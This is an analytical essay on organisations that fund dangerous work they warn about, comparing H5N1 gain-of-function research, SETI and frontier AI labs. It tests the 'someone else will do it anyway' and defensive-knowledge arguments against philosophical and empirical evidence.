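# Organisations that fund the capability they warn about, and when that is justified

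## Three fields in which people fund what they warn about

Some organisations fund or carry out work they say could cause a catastrophe. The clearest current examples are the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence, several of whose founders have said publicly that the technology could end humanity. US health agencies have also paid virologists to make a deadly bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, to learn how a pandemic might start. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought contact with an alien civilisation could go very badly for people, helped launch a $100 million search for one.

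An organisation that fears a capability can abstain from the work, pay someone else to do it, or do it itself. Abstaining looks like the obvious choice if nobody else would do the work, but less so if a rival would, or if the danger is coming anyway and the work would help people prepare. The choice therefore depends on the added risk, which is the risk with the organisation's participation minus the risk without it. An organisation can believe that a technology is extremely dangerous and that its own added risk is small, or even negative, without contradicting itself. The belief may still be false, and the organisation judging it usually has a stake in the answer.

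AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes five past cases, starting with the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists could calculate the risk. When press reports in 1999 led members of the public to fear that a new particle collider might destroy the planet, physicists could also point out that cosmic rays have bombarded the moon for billions of years without destroying it. AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate their risk. Virologists are in only a slightly better position. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites researchers who doubt that anyone can reliably weigh the risks of the most dangerous experiments against the benefits, partly because the data do not exist. In both fields, people have therefore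 had to decide without an agreed estimate of the risk, and they have mostly decided to go ahead.

### Viruses made more dangerous in order to study them

*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, defines gain-of-function research as any work in which researchers alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Gain-of-function research of concern is the small part of this work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful to people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government but cannot itself stop research, proposed the narrower term in 2016. The riskiest experiments produce what officials call enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which can spread widely and cause severe disease, and which have been made more transmissible or virulent in a laboratory. People often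 say "gain-of-function" when they mean only the dangerous part, and Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, blames that ambiguity for complicating a decade of policy and public debate.

The argument over this research intensified with two studies of H5N1 bird flu, which *Nature* and *Science* published in 2012. That April, Anthony Fauci, who then directed the infectious disease institute within the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the Senate that the world had seen about 600 confirmed human cases since 2003, and that nearly 60 percent of those patients had died (Fauci, 2012, *Dual Use Research of Concern*). Almost all the patients had caught the virus directly from birds. It did not pass efficiently from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could.

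Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands each modified the virus to find out whether genetic changes could make it more transmissible and how those changes would affect its ability to cause disease. They tested the modified viruses in ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people, and found that the viruses spread through the air from ferret to ferret.

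How far this applies to humans is uncertain. Fauci called the ferret a useful but imperfect model, and the best one available. The experiments did show that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), members of the NSABB wrote that this had been an open question and that knowing the answer would let societies prepare. They also judged the potential for public harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". The board at first advised against publishing the full details, and the researchers agreed to a temporary pause in such work.

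NIH had funded both studies, and its leaders defended them before the papers came out. In *A flu virus risk worth taking*, published in the *Washington Post*, Fauci, Nabel and Collins (2011) argued that "much good can come from generating a potentially dangerous virus in the laboratory". They wrote that health officials might spot a threatening strain months earlier if they knew which genetic changes to look for, but conceded that a pandemic virus might arise by a route that no laboratory had predicted. In a short statement of December 2011, also in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's collection, the World Health Organization said it was "deeply concerned" about the possible consequences of the research but wanted research of this kind to continue under proper conditions.

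### Listening for aliens, and calling out to them

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for signs of other civilisations, most often by scanning the sky for radio signals. Passive SETI does this without sending anything, while messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately transmitting messages to any civilisations that might exist. The two differ in risk because listening reveals nothing new about where the Earth is. AI Impacts and many astronomers call METI "Active SETI", which makes it sound like a more energetic version of the same activity.

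Hawking relied on this distinction, wanting people to listen for aliens but not to signal to them. On 20 July 2015 he joined the technology investor Yuri Milner at the Royal Society in London to launch Breakthrough Listen, which he called "critically important". Breakthrough Initiatives' *Yuri Milner and Stephen Hawking Announce $100 Million Breakthrough Initiative* (2015) describes it as a ten-year search covering the nearest million stars and 100 galaxies. But Hawking feared what aliens might do if they found us. An article in The Conversation summarises his reasoning that a civilisation able to reach us would probably be far more powerful, and might care about humans as little as humans care about bacteria. He compared such an encounter to the arrival of Cortés among the Aztecs.

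That is consistent, provided that listening is safe. Almost everyone in the field assumes it is, though the Conversation article mentions a colleague of its author who thought even listening was dangerous, because a message could work like a Trojan horse.

METI has drawn much wider opposition. AI Impacts recounts that in 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders signed a statement asking for a worldwide discussion before anyone transmitted again. One of them was Elon Musk, who by the end of that year had also co-founded an AI company whose founders considered AI dangerous.

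### AI companies whose founders warned about AI

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the most relevant here because a founder of each has publicly warned about the dangers of AI.

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. In a 2011 interview, Legg named AI as the leading risk to humanity this century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Sam Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December, Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI. Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 interview, he estimated the chance that AI would go catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent.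 In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

NIH funded the H5N1 work as ordinary influenza research, and the public argument about its dangers came after the results were in. Legg, by contrast, had worried about AI for years before most people had heard of DeepMind, and Altman warned about it ten months before OpenAI existed. These founders cannot claim the danger surprised them, and they say they entered the field because of it.

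### Who pays, who does the work, and who sets the rules

The funder, the organisation that does the work, and the body that sets the rules have different powers, though discussions of responsibility tend to treat them as one group. A funder can stop only the work it pays for, and a laboratory or company can stop only its own. A rule-setter with legal authority can stop everyone in its jurisdiction, but without that authority it relies on voluntary compliance.

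| Field | Who pays | Who does the work | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (the H5N1 studies) | The US government, through NIH | University of Wisconsin; Erasmus Medical Center | The US government, largely through conditions on its grants; the Dutch government, by permit |
| Passive SETI (Breakthrough Listen) | A private foundation | University astronomers and observatories | No regulator; a committee within the field publishes principles |
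| Frontier AI | Investors, parent companies and customers | The labs | Mostly the labs, with governments starting to legislate |

The Dutch H5N1 study comes closest to separating the funder from the body that gives permission. Erasmus won a US research contract but still needed permission from the Dutch government. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012) records that a Dutch ministry issued the permit in 2007, after an independent scientific committee had advised that the work would pose negligible risk under the conditions in the application. When the papers were ready, the Dutch government ran its own review. Collins (2012) said in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the US side respected that process.

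In the United States the roles overlap much more. According to GAO, the health department funds pathogen research, conducts some in its own laboratories, and reviews the risks of both. Under a 2017 framework, proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens go to a review above the agency that wants to fund them, but still within the department (the P3CO review). Epstein explains that this kind of higher review is meant to reduce conflicts of interest.

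A second problem with governing through grants is that the rules cover only the work the grants fund. Many US rules on risky experiments apply only to federally funded work, though some laws bind everyone, including the regulations on possessing certain listed pathogens. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

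The US government has since turned against the research it used to defend. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a wider category than gain-of-function research of concern that includes some work on threats to animals and crops. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban's broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Borderline proposals go to a new review body that the funding agencies set up and that advises them. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work by US organisations would take further legislation. So even after deciding that the risks outweighed the benefits,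 the government acted mainly by withdrawing its own funding.

SETI has a funder and people doing the work, but hardly anyone who sets rules. A foundation co-founded by Milner paid for Breakthrough Listen, according to Physics Today's *SETI gets a $100 million boost from philanthropy*. AI Impacts describes a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics as the closest thing the SETI community has to a regulator, but that committee has no power to compel anyone. This is self-governance, in which an organisation or profession writes and applies its own rules and can change them without outside consent.

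Frontier AI labs also govern themselves to a large extent, and they combine more of the roles than anyone in the other two fields. A lab builds the models, writes its own frontier safety framework (a published policy that ties safeguards, or a halt, to what its models can do or the risks they pose), and funds part of the next model from sales of the last one. Google DeepMind's main funder is its parent company. Outside investors can in principle refuse to put in more money, but they bought shares expecting the work to continue, so they are poorly suited to restraining it.

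### Where the comparison is weak

These cases differ in ways that affect what anyone can infer from one to another.

The officials who funded the H5N1 studies were mostly warning about nature. They feared that the virus would evolve in birds until it could spread between people, and they saw the laboratory version as a way to get ahead of it. They accepted that the laboratory virus was also a hazard, and Fauci, Nabel and Collins wrote that guarding against accident and misuse was imperative. But it was mainly the critics who treated the research itself as the threat. AI has no natural counterpart to this threat, since no frontier models will emerge if every lab stops building them. In the labs' reasoning, the outside threat comes instead from rival companies and countries. Unlike a flu virus, which doesn't mutate faster in the wild because a laboratory is studying it, a company may well speed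 up because a competitor has.

SETI is the weakest match. Very few researchers think searching is dangerous, so most people who fund or carry out a search do not fear what they are supporting. Milner, who funded the search, called it "the ultimate win–win". Hawking, who warned about making contact, was not the funder. The comparison is still useful because people in the field are trying to separate a safe activity from a closely related dangerous one, with no authority to enforce the distinction. AI labs would like to separate studying dangerous capabilities from creating them in a similar way, but this is much harder because a lab generally has to build a capable model before it can study one.

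The financial incentives also differ. Scientists have careers and grants at stake, which can bias their judgement, but NIH can drop one kind of influenza experiment and carry on with the rest of its work. A frontier lab sells the capability it warns about and would lose most of its business if it gave that capability up. The founders may be sincere, but their decision to keep building is poor evidence for the reasons they give, because a company that cared only about revenue would make the same decision.

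The reasons therefore have to be sound on their own, and three of them recur. The first, the replaceability argument, is that abstaining changes little because someone else would do the same work. The second is that the work produces knowledge people need to defend themselves. The third is that participants gain influence over how the work proceeds that outsiders lack.

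## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

"If we don't do it, someone else will" is a common defence of dangerous work, and as it stands it is incomplete. In full, the replaceability argument has five premises:

1. If the organisation abstains, someone else will do the same work.
2. The other party would do it less safely.
3. If the organisation takes part, the other party will not do the work as well.
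4. Taking part has no other serious bad effects, such as speeding up the whole field.
5. The difference that taking part makes to the outcome is all that matters in deciding whether to do it.

If all five premises are true, an organisation makes the world safer by doing the work it fears. People who use the argument usually state the first premise, imply the second, and leave out the rest. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about the premise that only the outcome matters. The other four are factual, and the one most often false is that the other party will stand aside.

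### George and the weapons laboratory

The standard example comes from *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a critique that the British philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find a job. He has poor health and small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. When George refuses, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

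Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, implies that George should take the job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams objected to how a utilitarian reaches this answer, without claiming that the answer was wrong. To a utilitarian, it makes no difference in itself whether harm results from what George does or from what someone else does after George refuses. Williams thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions. He also thought nobody could drop their deepest commitments whenever a calculation favoured it and still be acting as themselves. He called this demand an attack on a person's integrity, by which he meant wholeness, not honesty. His objection is about people, so it matters more to a researcher deciding whether to join a lab than to the lab itself.

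Jonathan Glover examined the excuse two years later in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He noticed that if it works for the weapons chemist, it seems to work for hired killers and torturers too, since somebody will always take those jobs. Yet he thought that anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find it very hard to refute. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, because a full description of the chemist's choice includes the equally qualified replacement who is waiting, and if everyone in exactly that position took the job, the outcome would be no worse.

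Glover thought the side effects gave better reasons to refuse. A chemist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, which the replacement might not have bothered to do. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues. A chemist who accepts makes it more respectable, and will look like a hypocrite if they keep campaigning against chemical weapons. Glover was also wary of the plan to take the job and work slowly, because people who act in bad faith at work every day may start to do so elsewhere.

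He conceded that these effects might not be enough to rule out the job for an obscure scientist with a large family to feed, but he thought they could matter enormously if someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell took it. Williams, too, had dismissed the influence of George's example partly because George was not in a public enough position. The founders of frontier AI labs are in such a position. When people who have called a technology a threat to humanity start companies to build it, investors and students may conclude that the danger is exaggerated, or that building it is a respectable response to the danger. Founders have to count that effect when they decide whether to build.

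Glover was less sympathetic to the appeal to integrity. He called it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover replied that keeping one's own hands clean can be self-indulgent when other people suffer as a result. We can admire someone's refusal and still think it was the wrong decision.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner discussed an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, someone else will. Gardner argued that even if the dealer is right about the total number of sales, he has to justify the sales he makes. He can point to the sales by others that he prevents, but only if preventing them is his reason for dealing. If he is in it for the money and happens to crowd out a worse dealer, he cannot use that defence.

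This is a demanding standard for an AI lab. The lab would have to be building in order to displace someone more dangerous, so it would need to check whether it was displacing anyone and be willing to stop if it wasn't.

### Putting the argument into numbers

In George's case there is only one vacancy, so if he takes the job, his rival cannot have it. Most organisations that use the argument are not competing for a single post and have to estimate how likely they are to displace anyone.

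Let S be the risk of a catastrophe if the careful organisation does the work, and O the risk if a rival does it. Let q be the chance that the rival will do the work only if the organisation abstains. Finally, let a be the extra risk that the organisation causes by speeding up the field. On risk alone, taking part is justified if

**S + a < q × O**

The left side is the risk the organisation creates, and the right side is the risk it prevents. The rival's risk is multiplied by q because the organisation prevents nothing if the rival was never going to do the work or will do it regardless.

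| What the rival does | Risk if the organisation abstains | Risk if it takes part | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only if the organisation abstains (chance q) | O | S + a | S + a − O |
| Works in either case | O | roughly O + S + a | roughly S + a |
| Never does the work | 0 | S + a | S + a |

Weighting each row by its probability gives an average added risk of about S + a − qO. The organisation passes the test when that figure is below zero.

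Suppose, for illustration, that S is 6 percent, O is 10 percent and a is 2 percent. If q is 0.9, the organisation brings a risk of 8 percent and prevents one of 9 percent, so it passes. If q is 0.7, it prevents only 7 percent and fails. The break-even point is 0.8, so even though this organisation is much safer than its rival, it has to be more than 80 percent confident that the rival will stand aside. If a were 4 percent, the organisation would fail even if it were certain of displacing the rival.

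The most common mistake is to compare S directly with O, which works only if the new company replaces its rival. If it joins the rival, the world faces both risks. Suppose the rival's work carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the new company's carries 6 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.94 × 0.90, or 84.6 percent. Adding the safer company therefore raises the total risk from 10 percent to 15.4 percent, before counting any effect of faster development. The increase would be smaller if the risks overlapped, for instance because the same flaw would cause both disasters, but joining would still not remove the rival's risk.

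This mistake is easy to make because the word "anyway" is ambiguous. The argument depends on a rival stepping in if we step back. But "someone else will do it anyway" can also mean that a rival will do the work whatever we do, in which case q is zero and the rival's existence is no reason to take part.

The speed-up is also easy to overlook, because one organisation's share of it may be too small to notice. Glover describes a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. When they return the next week, they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates, which hold a hundred beans each. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor should count a fraction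 of the total rather than zero. If several labs together bring a dangerous technology forward by a year, the same reasoning applies to each lab's share.

### Viruses that might evolve anyway

In January 2013, 40 influenza researchers published a letter ending their voluntary pause on H5N1 transmission studies. They acknowledged that the research was "not without risk", according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. But they concluded that because a virus able to spread between mammals might also emerge in nature, "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks" (quoted in MDedge). Kawaoka went further in WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013), saying that "not doing the research is really putting us in danger".

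In this version of the argument, the rival is nature. H5N1 keeps evolving in birds whether or not a laboratory has made a transmissible strain, so the laboratory's work does not replace the natural risk, and q is zero. The work adds a risk of accident or misuse to the natural one.

The research might still be worth doing if the results helped people prevent or survive a natural pandemic. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka made that case in October 2012 in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*. They argued that nobody could fully assess the natural threat without more experiments, though they conceded that the benefits "may or may not result in immediate applications". Because this argument is about the value of knowledge, it needs evidence that the knowledge would help, not only that the natural risk exists.

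Virologists could instead have argued, with some support, that other laboratories would do the work. The two ferret studies came out about a month apart. Although the United States had still not settled its funding rules when the pause ended, Fouchier expected to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). One laboratory or one funder could not have stopped the research by abstaining. But neither team had displaced the other, and NIH had paid for both.

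A careful laboratory that publishes its methods may also create the less careful rival it says it is pre-empting. Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, supported the research and trusted both teams, but he told CIDRAP that he worried about who else would use the published details. He was concerned about terrorists, but also about vaccine companies with imperfect safety measures and universities with older facilities or less training. In the formula, this risk belongs in *a*.

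The researchers declared that the benefits outweighed the risks before anyone had quantified either. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent assessment had compared the risks with the benefits. *Nature*, which had published the letter and one of the original studies, also said in an editorial that such an assessment was still lacking.

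### Signals that other telescopes might receive

A funder of passive SETI who feared contact could say that listening does not create a signal, and that any signal reaching the Earth will reach other telescopes even if one receiver is switched off. This is reasonable, but the funder hardly needs the argument, because if listening is safe, S is close to zero and there is little risk to excuse.

It matters more if the danger is what people do after a detection, such as sending a reply. Then q depends on the signal. Many observatories might eventually pick up a strong signal that repeated for years, but a faint or brief one might go unnoticed unless somebody paid for an unusually large search. Breakthrough Listen was meant to be such a search. It would be hard to argue both that the project could find signals others would miss and that it made no difference to whether anyone found them.

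Finding a signal first would not stop others from replying to it. Once the discoverers announced where it came from, others could point their own equipment in the same direction.

### Rivals at the AI frontier

Anthropic gave its version of the argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company calls its position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety. Anthropic also has reasons to do with safety research and influence, which don't require it to displace anyone. As a replaceability argument, though, its position has the same problem as the claim that someone else will do it anyway. If rivals will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, they will also build it while Anthropic is building, so Anthropic's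 risk is added to theirs.

The history of the labs fits this reading. OpenAI joined DeepMind in the field, and Anthropic later joined them both. The arrival of a worried competitor did not make any of them withdraw, and all three are still building frontier models. Each newcomer may have prevented a more reckless company from forming, but nobody can observe whether it did.

There are now plenty of rivals. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. It calls the market for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, far more crowded. The leaders are close together. On 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company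 Moonshot, at 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time. For each leading open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gaps were similar for earlier models on the day they came out, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

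Other estimates are broadly similar, though some are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and its earlier estimate was three. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also points out that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released, in which case the true gap is wider.

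These figures support the claim that someone else will do the work. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, other companies would probably offer models as capable as its current ones within months, and some already come close. The lags might be longer without the leaders, because followers can learn from what the leaders have done. But the same figures count against the claim that Anthropic is holding anyone back, since its rivals have kept releasing models while it competes with them.

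A defender of Anthropic could answer that a lab displaces some of its rivals' work even if it doesn't put them out of business. This is more plausible, because skilled researchers and advanced chips are scarce, and a researcher who works at Anthropic is not working for a less careful company. The effect of money is harder to judge, because Anthropic's investors might otherwise have backed a rival or invested outside AI. In this version, q is the share of rivals' dangerous work that Anthropic's existence prevents. It could well be above zero, but nobody has shown that it is anywhere near the 0.8 required in the example above.

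Displacement could also mean building a system before rivals do. If most of the danger comes from the first system to pass some threshold, a careful company could do some good by building that system, even with several rivals close behind. But its lead would have to last long enough to be useful. On Raschka's figures, a capability that a leading lab releases today could be available in a downloadable model in three to six months.

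Anthropic's work may also speed up AI progress. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said that it did not want to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model in Raschka's comparison, and earlier Claude models were the first to reach the levels Kimi and Ergo have now matched. Other labs were close enough that Anthropic may have brought those levels forward only slightly. Still, a leading company cannot assume that the speed-up, *a*, is negligible, and models of racing suggest that a competitor's progress can push others to take more risks.

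The replaceability argument justifies a frontier lab only if the lab displaces a more dangerous actor, and by doing so prevents more risk than it adds through its own work and through speeding up everyone else. Evidence of that would be fairly specific, such as a reckless competitor that cancelled a model, failed to raise money or lost the staff it needed because the careful lab was there.

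## The argument that risky work produces knowledge needed for defence

An organisation that can't show it is holding back a rival can still defend dangerous work by pointing to what people learn from it. The influenza researchers made this argument when they ended their pause in 2013.

The argument has three steps: the work produces knowledge, the knowledge makes people safer, and no safer method would protect them equally well. The first step is usually the easiest to show, and people often don't go on to show the other two. After the US government announced in July 2026 that it would stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, objected that this "undermines our primary defense". His comments in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) don't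 name any vaccine, drug or early warning that came from the research.

### What virologists learned, and whether it led to vaccines

In its January 2026 report, GAO tried to establish what gain-of-function research of concern had achieved. Its literature search found 11 relevant publications from 2019 to 2024, but only two were research articles. Seven were commentaries, and the others were an e-book and a news update. GAO also reviewed seven government, international and policy reports, one of them from 2016, and interviewed eight experts.

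The sources generally agreed that the research had advanced scientific understanding. Six gave examples. Five of them cited the H5N1 ferret studies, and two cited work from 2013 and 2015 that helped show that some horseshoe bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. Seven of the eight experts also agreed, though one of the seven called the advances incremental.

People disagreed more about whether risky research had helped produce vaccines and treatments, partly because they used different standards. Some sources credited the research with adding to a general understanding of a pathogen, which vaccine developers might draw on years later. Others counted an experiment only if developers had used it directly. Two sources that applied the stricter standard concluded that past experiments on bird flu and coronaviruses had not led directly to a vaccine or treatment.

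GAO's eight experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One who thought it had helped said that it let scientists produce the COVID-19 virus quickly so that they could test a vaccine. One who disagreed said that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous strain made in a laboratory will ever appear in nature. GAO chose the experts to give a range of views, so the even split doesn't show how opinion divides across the field. Four had written articles that GAO found in its search. GAO picked the other four because two had emphasised the benefits and two the risks.

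GAO also used a broad definition, which covered any change to a microorganism that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. One of its examples of a practical benefit was research on self-spreading vaccines to protect wild animals from Ebola. That research is very different from making bird flu more transmissible, so evidence that the whole category has been useful is only weak evidence that its most dangerous part has been.

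The virologists' own arguments contain the same confusion. Felicia Goodrum and other virologists defended gain-of-function research by citing approved products, including COVID-19 vaccines that use a harmless carrier virus. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, a 2023 reply, calls this a red herring, because the carrier virus cannot replicate and nobody feared it would start a pandemic. According to the reply, none of the listed experiments that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

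Useful results may take time, as one policy report in GAO's review noted, but the ferret studies are now 14 years old. In *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued that the expected benefits had yet to appear five years after the studies were published. In *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues (2022) complained that nobody had adequately checked what benefits such research had brought.

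### What the H5N1 studies promised, and what happened in 2024

Fouchier and Kawaoka had described benefits specific enough to check. At a January 2013 press conference reported by Scientific American, Fouchier said that knowing which genetic changes made the virus airborne should improve surveillance, and that having the modified viruses would help researchers identify vaccines and drugs. Kawaoka said that strains respond differently to treatment and prevention, so it helps to test against the right one.

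Health officials had already started to use the surveillance findings. In June 2012, on the day Fouchier's paper came out, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published an inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 and their effects, for people who monitor or study the virus. A CDC spokesman said in CIDRAP News' *CDC unveils new pandemic preparedness tools* (2012) that the agency had waited for the paper so that it could include Fouchier's results. This is the clearest evidence that the findings reached the people meant to use them.

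H5N1 reached US dairy cattle in 2024. When a person in Texas caught it, CDC sequenced the virus and looked for signs that it was adapting to mammals. CDC's *Technical Update* (2024) reports one change associated with such adaptation, which had appeared before in infected people and other mammals with no sign of further spread among people. The protein that the virus uses to attach to cells had none of the changes that would help it recognise mammalian cells. CDC concluded that the risk to the general public was still low.

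This is the sort of check Fouchier had in mind, but CDC's analysis cites neither ferret study, and it cites other research for the one worrying change. CDC's scientists may well have drawn on the 2012 results, either through the inventory or because they were well known in the field. But the published analysis doesn't show that the scientists would have reached a different conclusion without those results.

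The vaccine benefit is harder to find. CDC reported that the Texas virus closely matched two existing candidate vaccine viruses, which manufacturers can use as a starting point for making a vaccine. According to the FDA, both were based on viruses collected in nature, one from an infected person and the other from a duck, the American wigeon. Preparing for the Texas virus therefore did not require a transmissible strain made in a laboratory.

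*Why scientists say we are fighting H5N1 bird flu with one hand* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that at least 65 people in the United States had caught H5N1 by December 2024, most of them farm workers with mild symptoms. The scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether the ferret studies had helped. The virologist Michael Imperiale called them extremely useful blueprints of what to watch for. Seema Lakdawala, an influenza researcher at Emory University, said other gain-of-function experiments on H5N1, from about ten years earlier, had helped people prepare. Neither named a decision officials had made differently because of the research.

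Richard Webby, who directs a World Health Organization centre on animal influenza, thought that officials would have understood the virus better if this kind of research had been more widely accepted. On that view, the benefits look small partly because stigma and regulation kept scientists away. That may be true, but nobody can confirm it because the research wasn't done.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times that officials needed to know which animals had the virus, who had been near them and how sick those people became. He couldn't think of how gain-of-function studies would have helped. The bioethicist Nicholas Evans called it "kind of nonsense" to suggest that such specialised research would have made a material difference when the responsible agencies had shown so little interest in the outbreak.

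A better argument for the studies is that they showed H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which might have persuaded governments to prepare. But the US government was already preparing, through a $7.1 billion programme that President George W. Bush had set up years before the experiments.

Even a reliable list of warning signs helps only if someone spots them in time and acts on them. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) doubted that either would happen. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, affecting over five million birds. Over the same period, a major US database received only about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old when they became available to others.

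Lipsitch and Galvani also pointed to H7N9, another bird flu virus. It had already infected people and could spread through the air between ferrets, yet most live bird markets in China stayed open. Since such a strong warning had so little effect, they saw no reason to expect a faster response to a virus that matched a laboratory strain.

### Whether a safer experiment would do

Lipsitch and Galvani based their ethical case on the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on people. The Code requires an experiment to produce useful results that researchers could not get any other way. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that experiments that put the whole public at risk should meet at least that standard.

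US policy contains a similar test. Epstein quotes the 2017 guidance, which permits a project only if no "feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" would carry less risk. Whether a project passes can depend on how the question is framed. A researcher who asks whether a particular virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals will find it hard to be certain without making one that does. If the question is how to reduce deaths in the next flu pandemic, there are many other things to try, including a vaccine that works against all strains.

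Lipsitch and Galvani therefore wanted reviewers to compare public health benefits instead of scientific questions. Evans (2018) similarly objected in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that the rule overlooks how different experiments can serve the same values.

Lipsitch and Galvani's alternatives include computer models of viral proteins, laboratory tests on single proteins, and comparisons of viruses that already infect birds and people. Researchers could also work with seasonal flu strains, to which most people have some immunity. These methods are often cheaper and let scientists examine many more variants, which is useful because the effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus. Changes that helped one H5N1 strain attach to human-type receptors did not help more recent strains do so. A list of warning signs based on one or two strains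 may therefore mislead people about the next strain.

A 2024 study of the cattle virus used a safer method to find out how easily a viral protein could switch to human-type receptors. The researchers worked with the isolated protein and never gave that ability to a whole virus, The Microbiologist reports. But the method is limited because, according to the same report, changes in receptor binding don't guarantee that a virus will spread between people.

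The virologists' strongest reply is that risky work produces knowledge needed for defence. Transmission depends on many parts of a virus working together, so nobody can observe it in a single protein. GAO found one policy report that said some knowledge comes only from gain-of-function methods. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023) defends the general approach by its history, which includes the discovery that DNA is the genetic material. But its examples cover all gain-of-function research, most of which could never start a pandemic.

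Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that a full understanding of human transmissibility would eventually require studies with intact viruses. Both sides therefore accept that some questions can't be fully answered without such studies, but they disagree about whether protecting people requires answering them. Evidence from the 2024 outbreak supports the critics on vaccines. It is less clear whether they are right about surveillance, because the ferret results were incorporated into a tool that officials could use.

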